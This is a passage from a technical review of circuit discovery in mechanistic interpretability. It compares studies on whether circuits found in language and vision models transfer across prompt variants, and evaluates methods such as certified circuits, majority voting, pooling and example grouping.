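At (0, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3}, and at (1, 0, 0) it is {x1}. Neither set is sufficient in the other's context. At (1, 1, 1) both are sufficient, so whether a set found there transfers to (0, 1, 1) depends on which one the search returns. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the first context has no set that is sufficient in the second.

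Tests on language models give scores instead of a yes or no, and the right comparison is between circuits tested on the same prompts. Suppose a circuit scores 0.9 on its own prompts and 0.6 on prompts from another template. If a circuit of the same size found on the second template also scores 0.6 there, the first circuit transfers fully, and its score drops because the second template is harder to explain with a circuit of that size.

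### Early tests outside the original context

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models instead of circuits. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the queries and keys that determine which positions the second layer's attention head attends to. One method kept only the few directions that best captured the queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences, so those directions are effectively a kept set.

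With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but not the finer distinctions needed elsewhere.

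Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, had the opposite problem. It matched the original on unfamiliar structures but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the model generalises.

Four-layer models trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplified versions matched the originals less closely on other programming languages, especially when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy repeated text left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no such gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

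Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to choose the directions may lack something the new inputs require, or it may contain the right feature too weakly for the method to keep it. More varied data would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. They simplified one component at a time in small models, so they did not measure how large the errors would be for a whole circuit.

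In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the manually identified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small on altered prompts. One version adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then appear twice, so a method that discards repeated names should leave no answer. A harder version mentions Mary three times. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

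| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit divided by model | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The full model performed worse on the new prompts, but the circuit's performance barely dropped because of how the test isolates it. In the original circuit, only the second "John" can send information to the heads that detect repeated names. The test replaces the signals from all other words with averages, so these heads receive no sign that "Mary" is also repeated, and they reliably steer the output away from "John". In the full model, both signals are present and compete.

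To match the model better, Nainani and colleagues added connections from the repeated mentions of Mary. The two new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original, but 120 and 130 connections instead of 110. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well. That is fair for the heads, but the original connections are not sufficient on the new prompts. The original circuit gives the right answer, but its score of 2.59 shows that it doesn't preserve the model's behaviour.

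### Transfer between versions of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report a much larger transfer table in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. Versions of a task differ in complexity, wording or the kind of name, and each comparison changes only one of these.

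For each version, they scored the connections with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% and tested that circuit on 200 other prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each used only on tasks it could do reasonably well. The circuits are far from minimal, since 5% is about 1,600 connections in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in the Llama model.

Some differences between scores arise only because a test uses a limited number of prompts. Rai and colleagues estimate a noise floor for this variation:

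1. Draw two random samples, with replacement, from a version's test prompts.
2. Score that version's own circuit on both samples and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the value that 95% of the differences don't exceed.

A transfer fails if the circuit's score is lower than that of the circuit found on the target version by more than the larger of the two versions' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. One floor was about 122 points, because the full model scored almost the same as the fully ablated model, so they dropped the only comparison that used it. That left 136 pairs:

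| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The position of the object in the list had a large effect. In the Qwen model, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit found on questions about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those questions and did transfer to questions about the first, where it scored 1.22.

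Seven pairs failed in both directions. In all three models, these included the pair in which the names in IOI prompts were replaced with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls for this pair were 27 and 13 points. Other failures were milder. In the Llama model, the circuit for IOI prompts with three people scored 0.91 on two-person prompts with an extra sentence, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on those prompts. This shortfall counts as a failure because it exceeds the floor of 4.7 points, but anyone who accepts a loss of ten points would call the circuit sufficient in both contexts.

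The rule is also lenient in that it penalises only scores that are too low. In the Qwen model, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the full model's response, and this counts as successful transfer. The original IOI circuit would also count as transferring to the prompts that mention Mary three times. If scores far above 1 counted as failures too, fewer pairs would transfer.

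A poor circuit can also make transfer look one-way. The Qwen circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuit for lists of two scored 0.82 on them. The two-object circuit therefore transferred easily, but the three-object circuit failed on lists of two. The search for the three-object circuit may have gone badly, which is a simpler explanation than one mechanism including the other.

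The noise floor would not show that, because it accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used for the search. Circuits found from separate halves of the same version's data had a Jaccard index of just 0.58. Repeating each search and testing the resulting circuits on each other would give a floor that includes this variation.

Overlap between two circuits only weakly predicted whether they transferred. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The circuits for adding two and three numbers had an index of only 0.36, yet each did the other's task as well as that task's own circuit. The Llama circuits for three people and for the extra sentence had a higher index, 0.47, but failed in both directions.

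### One circuit for two tasks

If different versions of a task use different mechanisms, a search on a mixture of them might be expected to produce a circuit that works badly. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from whole tasks. In the Llama model, they ran a search on 300 addition prompts and 300 entity-binding prompts, again keeping the top 5% of connections:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
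|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit matches or beats each of them on that circuit's own task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that the prompts needed different computations. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

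The make-up of the mixed circuit supports this. Of its connections, 28% appear in both the addition and entity-binding circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it does addition equally well. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore unnecessary or replaceable, and the size limit was large enough for one circuit to handle both tasks.

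The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, where no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. The two tasks didn't need equal shares of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone when only 30% of the prompts were IOI.

Two of the nine pairs tested with plain EAP were exceptions, both in the Llama model. For addition and entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08, so it largely failed on one task. For entity binding and IOI, the separate circuits already transferred to some extent, so there was little difference between them for mixing to hide. Mixing can therefore hide a second mechanism, but doesn't always. Grouping the prompts before the search might help.

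### Changing only how common the words are

Makou and colleagues held the sentence pattern fixed and changed only the frequency of the words. They sorted lower-case words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target next. Three samples per condition in each of five models gave the 75 circuits described earlier.

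Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from different samples of one band. In Pythia-410m, the average Jaccard index was 0.430 between bands and 0.446 within them, and the gap was at most 0.032 in every model. Most of the difference between two circuits therefore came from rerunning the search on new prompts. Even so, circuits kept 99–102% of their accuracy when tested on another sample from the same band.

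#### How well the circuits transfer

On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. Makou and colleagues also started with the connections found in all five conditions, added further connections from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose. In Pythia-410m, accuracy rose by 45.0 points on that band and by an average of 43.4 points on the others, a "transfer efficiency" of 96%. Across the models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most about three points.

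The paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition. But adding them closes the whole gap between the starting set and the full circuit, while in another of its tests, connections unique to one condition added almost nothing. The calculation therefore appears to include every connection in a band's circuit that is outside the starting set, which makes it close to a test of the whole circuit.

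Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rare ones. The rare-word circuits were slightly larger, which may explain part of this gap. The two figures also come from different prompts, so the gap could also reflect the difficulty of the words as well as the quality of the circuits.

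The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band was small but statistically significant under resampling ablation. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This evidence is weak because zero ablation left the larger models' circuits near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was at least twice as large as under resampling ablation, though less certain.

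#### A core that most conditions share

The connections common to all five conditions, which did poorly in the edge-level tests described earlier, recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

Backup or alternative connections can explain why the connections common to every search are insufficient while those found in most searches are sufficient. Suppose a task needs connection a and either b or c, and five searches return {a, b}, {a, b}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, c}. The only connection common to all five is a, which is insufficient without b or c. The connections found at least three times are {a, b}, which is sufficient. A majority rule can also fail, for instance if there are five alternatives and each search returns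 a different one, so the resulting set must still be tested for sufficiency.

#### Swapping activations between bands

An interchange intervention works like resampling ablation, but it tests whether the output changes to match the other prompt. Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run from another band. If both bands represent the answer the same way, the model should produce the first prompt's target.

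At the most effective layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers had no effect, so the test is sensitive to where the information is.

This is strong evidence that the bands share a format for the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the most effective layers were late, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. Most of the computation is over by then, and two different computations could have produced the same final representation.

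Word frequency did affect how far into the network the prediction settled. The researchers read predictions from intermediate layers and found that those for rare words reached their final form 78–90% of the way through the network, compared with 61–72% for common words. They found the same delay in the full models and in the circuits, but could not explain it.

#### Whether the test can detect a real difference

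Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of each prompt set which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's final token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

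Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in those later layers did the reverse. This showed, before any circuit search began, that the six models used separate routes for copying and for recalling memorised answers.

Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between samples and had an average overlap of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. They were right 58% of the time when tested on the other rule, with their own rule's answer as the alternative. The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. The control is less informative about subtler cases, such as two routes in a pretrained model that share many heads and differ in a few.

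#### Subject–verb agreement

In the agreement task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun nearer the verb had the opposite number from the subject. Only three frequency bands could be matched for word length. Transfer efficiency across these bands was 94–99%. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits had a significant advantage on their own band (1.9 percentage points). Connections found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

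Rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits in this task, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. The one-way pattern in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency. Makou and colleagues did not repeat the interchange interventions on this task, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is narrower.

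#### What the design could miss

ACDC either keeps or removes a connection at all token positions at once. The model could use the same connection at different positions for two bands, and a transferred circuit would keep it at both, which could make transfer look better than it is. A check of the positions found only slight differences between bands, but it did not search for position-specific circuits. The model could also use different features inside the same component for two bands, and a circuit made of whole components would not show this.

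The study covers one family of models and two tasks with fixed sentence patterns. The test on the copying task could reliably detect an average advantage of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but not a much smaller one. In ordinary text, rare words tend to be longer than common ones and to appear in different sentences, which could still produce differences that these prompts exclude.

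### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they change different aspects of the input. Substituting a rarer word in the same place doesn't change the required procedure, which is to find the earlier sequence and copy what came next. But moving the queried object from first to eighth in a list, or adding a third person to a sentence, can change which positions the model has to compare. The clustering of IOI circuits by name order is consistent with this explanation.

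On the most similar task, continuing repeated sequences, Rai and colleagues found that all nine pairs of circuits, across three models, transferred in both directions, although the versions of the task differed in how much of the preceding text the model had to match. The overlap within some pairs was as low as 0.40, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits with different connections performed similarly.

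Part of the remaining difference comes from how the studies summarise a table. Makou and colleagues also removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts and found new circuits in Pythia-160m:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They average both directions and report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. But the circuit found on standard prompts does better than the one found on short prompts on both kinds of prompt, by 12 points on the standard ones. Under the rule Rai and colleagues use, this would probably count as one-way transfer. The same four results can therefore be read as showing that both circuits transfer or that only one does.

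The two studies also measure performance differently. Makou and colleagues mainly report how often the circuit gives the right answer, whereas Rai and colleagues report how much of the model's logit difference it preserves. A circuit that halves the logit difference on every prompt could still give the right answer each time, so it could transfer perfectly when measured by accuracy but fail when measured by logit difference.

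The findings are compatible, but they don't establish that structural changes are generally harmful and word changes harmless, because the searches, circuit sizes and models all differed. A better comparison would change word frequency and sentence structure in the same task, with the same search and several samples of each, and report every cell of the table by both measures.

### How to read a transfer result

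If two different sets are each sufficient in both contexts, the difference between them is no reason to infer different mechanisms. Their sufficiency doesn't prove a single mechanism either, since {x1} and {x2, x3} are both sufficient at (1, 1, 1) but produce the output by separate routes. A useful next check is whether the units the sets share are sufficient alone. If they are, the other units may reflect only how the search selected units. If they aren't, the sets may contain real alternatives, and removing one while measuring the other can help show how they are related.

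If the set found in each context fails in the other, a plausible explanation is that the contexts use different mechanisms, provided that each set works well in its own context and repeated searches within a context give circuits that transfer to each other. The size of the failure matters too, because a loss of six points may be statistically clear without making a set useless. A search on the combined prompts may still find a set that works in both contexts. That set would support a broader claim of sufficiency, but it wouldn't establish that the contexts share a mechanism, as the mixed-task circuits show.

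One-way transfer, where the set found in context A is sufficient in context B but B's set is not sufficient in A, is the hardest result to interpret. A's set may contain everything both contexts need, it may simply be larger, or B's set may be poor. Comparing sets of equal size and checking each set's score in its own context can separate some of these explanations. Pruning A's set on B's prompts also helps. If some units are unnecessary in B but essential in A, then A probably requires an extra step.

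## Finding sets that hold across contexts

A set often fails in a new context because it depends too much on the particular examples used to find it. A researcher can reduce that dependence by keeping only the parts that consistently turn up in repeated searches, by searching across several contexts at once, or by sorting the examples into groups and finding a set for each group.

### Voting on each part

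Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn agreement between searches into a guarantee. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p_del, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the search selects each part (a neuron or a connection).
3. Keep a part if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and drop it if the search omits it in more than a share τ.
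4. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.95, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is 5.67, so r = 5.

To see why the formula holds, suppose someone replaces five examples. A run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and its result is then the same as on the original dataset. The edits can therefore affect at most 41% of runs. A part the search selected in 95% of runs still appears in at least 54% of them, which is a majority. With six edits, the guaranteed share would fall to 48%.

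The proof shows only that most runs still agree about each certified part, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. If 54% of runs agree about a part, that is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure might abstain on that part after the edits. It might also start keeping parts on which it had abstained.

The theorem covers which parts belong to the circuit when the dataset is slightly edited. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit is sufficient, even on the original examples, whereas the certificates of Hadad and colleagues bound the error of a fixed circuit. Suppose again that a task needs connection a and either b or c, and that the search selects b in 60% of runs and c in 40%. At τ = 0.95 the procedure keeps only a, so the resulting circuit is stable but insufficient.

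The deletion rate also changes what the vote measures. Suppose f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) is given 100 inputs. For 60 of them, (0, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3}, and for the other 40, (1, 0, 0), it is {x1}. Suppose also that the search returns the smallest set that is sufficient for every input it receives. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a run has about ten inputs, almost always of both kinds, so the procedure keeps all three variables. At 0.99, a run has one input on average. The search selects x1 in 33% of runs and x2 and x3 in 45%, so the procedure abstains on everything. When inputs have different sufficient sets, the procedure can therefore return a stable set that combines two mechanisms or no variables at all, depending on the deletion rate.

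### How certified circuits perform on shifted data

Anani and colleagues looked for circuits among 3,840 channels of the image classifier ResNet-101. They found one circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 images per class and a certified radius of one edit. For each circuit, they then set all other channels to zero and measured how often the circuit recognised images of its class.

The table includes three sets of shifted images. The ImageNet-C images are blurred, the OOD-CV images have unusual backgrounds, poses and weather, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers misclassify. The share of channels kept is in brackets.

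| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate in every row, but accuracy is a poor measure of sufficiency here. On ImageNet-A, a circuit that is right 94% of the time doesn't preserve the behaviour of a model that is right 7% of the time. The test also used only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

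Two other choices favoured both kinds of circuit. The ImageNet test reused the images from the search, and each figure is for the circuit size that did best on that test set. Someone with unlabelled images of a new kind couldn't choose the size that way.

Comparing the two kinds of circuit is more informative, since both had these advantages. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than the ordinary circuit but worse than the certified one, so the strict threshold helped. For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Leaving out neurons that respond to a common background could help when the background changes.

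The size of the gain varied widely. The table reports results for channels chosen by relevance score. When Anani and colleagues chose channels by activation strength instead, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 20% to 36%. On a vision transformer, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by no more than about two percentage points on any dataset.

For language, they used EAP-IG on 100 prompts per task to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The shifted prompts contained distracting clauses. Each cell gives accuracy, with the share of connections kept in brackets.

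| Task and test prompts | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, similar | 100% (30%) | 100% (12.9%) |
| IOI, shifted | 99% (80%) | 100% (48.7%) |
| Harder IOI, similar | 100% (20%) | 100% (12.5%) |
| Harder IOI, shifted | 85% (30%) | 91% (29.7%) |
| Greater-than, similar | 100% (4%) | 100% (1.0%) |
| Greater-than, shifted | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

Certification mainly made these circuits smaller. It improved accuracy most on the harder IOI prompts with distractions, where the full model scored only 79%. The IOI circuits also needed far more connections to handle the distractions, with or without certification.

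The certified radii for language ranged from 8 to 59 edits, but the largest ones depend on how runs with no prompts are handled. With 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 0.99, 37% of runs delete every prompt, and the formula counts those runs. If a program redraws them instead, the same argument guarantees a radius of only 33 replaced prompts at τ = 0.95, rather than 59.

Large radii also require a lot of data. With 50 images per class, accuracy dropped sharply beyond about three edits, and the procedure abstained on 50–75% of channels. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits did better than ordinary ones on every image set.

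The 1,000 runs don't have to take much computing time. Attribution methods score each example separately, so a program can save the scores and recombine them for each run. This took 2.4 seconds per image class, compared with 1.0 second for a single search. ACDC can't reuse scores this way, because each of its tests depends on what it has already removed. Makou and colleagues needed about ten GPU-hours per ACDC circuit, so 1,000 runs would take about 10,000.

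### Keeping what most searches select

A majority vote over a few searches is more practical for ACDC. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in two or more. For models with a billion parameters or more, they recommend five searches. In their copying task, 27–79% of connections were missing from at least one of three searches on words of similar frequency, so a single search gives little indication of which connections are stable.

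In the example with b and c, a majority vote is likely to keep b, while the strict threshold keeps neither. For subject–verb agreement, the sets of connections found in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions had 28–367 members, and the worst set kept 89% of the original circuit's accuracy.

Combining repeated searches also raised accuracy on the copying task by about five percentage points. The paper attributes this gain in one place to a majority vote and in another to keeping every connection found in any search. The difference matters because a majority vote also removes connections, whereas keeping all of them can only enlarge the set.

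A majority vote can fail when contexts need different parts. If 60% of searches use inputs that need {x2, x3} and 40% use inputs that need {x1}, the majority set is {x2, x3}, which fails on the second kind of input. Average accuracy could still be high despite this failure if the second kind is rare.

Researchers can also check whether scores agree across samples, instead of comparing the finished circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that 9.1% of GPT-2 small's connections on IOI had positive EAP-IG scores in some samples and negative scores in others. They resampled the data ten times and kept a connection only if a confidence interval for its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

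This filter improved the circuits' performance on the task but often made them match the model less closely. In all six combinations of model and task, it raised the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when scores exceed 1. In four of the six, it also moved the curve further from the ideal value of 1. For IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average distance from 1 rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

The filter is also less strict than it sounds, because the interval narrows as the number of resamples grows. Suppose the threshold is zero and a connection's average score is half its standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them are negative. The connection fails with 10 resamples but passes with 16, although its effect is no more consistent.

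### Searching on several contexts together

A search on pooled examples looks for one set that works for all of them. This gives the widest coverage and requires only one search. Rai and colleagues used mixed-task circuits to show that one set can work for two tasks even when neither task's own circuit works for the other.

The pooled set may be larger than any single context requires. For the 100 inputs to f, it contains all three variables, though no input needs more than two. Under a tight size limit, the search might have to accept a set that fails in one context, most likely one with few examples, because its scores have little influence on the average.

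A circuit found by pooling contexts also doesn't show which of its connections belong to which context. This was true even though, across all the mixtures that Rai and colleagues tried, 88–99% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits.

### Grouping examples before the search

Rai and colleagues' remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the examples first:

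1. Score every connection separately for each example with EAP-IG.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per example, and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Search for a circuit in each group.
5. Test every circuit on new examples from every group, and compare the results with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

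The random groups are an important control, since circuits from any two samples will differ somewhat.

In all three models, every group the method produced contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 small, each group's circuit did well on its own task and scored near zero on almost all examples of the other. Circuits from random groups did well on both tasks, because each random group contained examples from both.

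Separating versions of a single task was harder. Rai and colleagues started with the seven pairs of versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For IOI, every example fell into a group dominated by one version. For entity binding, 87–99% did, compared with 50% for random groups. But the circuits clearly divided the versions in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups produced a division in two of the pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random groups.

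In Qwen2.5-7B, the grouping didn't separate entity-binding lists punctuated with commas from those punctuated with periods, and each group contained equal numbers of both. Keeping them together may be right, since the circuit found on the comma lists scored 1.07 on the period lists, while the period lists' own circuit scored only 0.45. The period circuit also did worse on the comma lists, but a poor search for that circuit would explain this even if both kinds of list use the same mechanism.

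Choosing the number of groups is another weakness. An automatic rule typically produced about ten groups from mixtures of two or three versions. Rai and colleagues therefore used the known number of versions, which a researcher exploring an unfamiliar task wouldn't have. Noise in the attribution scores can also affect the grouping. A less variable score such as CEAP might help, but they didn't test it.

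Researchers also have no settled way to assign a new example to a group. Rai and colleagues check coverage by giving each test example the best score that any of the circuits achieves on it. This shows that a suitable circuit exists, but it requires trying them all. Using the circuits on new prompts requires a rule for choosing one beforehand.

### Choosing a method

The table applies each method to the 100 inputs to f, assuming that the grouping separates the two kinds of input correctly.

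| Method | Set returned | Sufficient at (0, 1, 1)? | Sufficient at (1, 0, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified vote, deletion rate 0.99 | empty | no | no |
| Majority vote over single-input searches | {x2, x3} | yes | no |
| Search on all inputs together | {x1, x2, x3} | yes | yes |
| Grouping, then a search per group | {x2, x3} and {x1} | first set | second set |

Voting is the best choice when the examples share a template and the circuit may depend on which ones the search used. The certified version suits attribution methods and datasets of several hundred examples or more, while three to five searches and a majority vote suit ACDC. One can check for failure by adding the parts on which the vote abstained or was split and testing the circuit again. If its faithfulness rises sharply towards 1, the vote has probably removed parts that can replace each other. If the procedure abstains on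 most parts, the dataset is too small for the deletion rate or the examples need different sets.

Pooling is suitable when one set has to work in several known contexts and it doesn't matter how the model handles each one. The pooled set's scores should be reported separately for each context, since an average could hide a failure in one of them. If pruning the pooled set on each context gives sets that don't transfer to the other contexts, the pooled set has failed as an explanation of a single mechanism.

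Grouping examples is the best way to learn whether the model uses different mechanisms, especially when nobody knows in advance which examples belong together. If the templates are already labelled, running a separate search on each and testing for transfer is simpler. The grouping has failed if random groups give equally distinct circuits, or if each group's circuit works just as well on the other groups.

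With any of these methods, a researcher can leave one template out of the whole procedure and test whether the result transfers to it. Certified circuits need this test too, because replacing every prompt with one from a new template is a far larger change than their guarantee covers.
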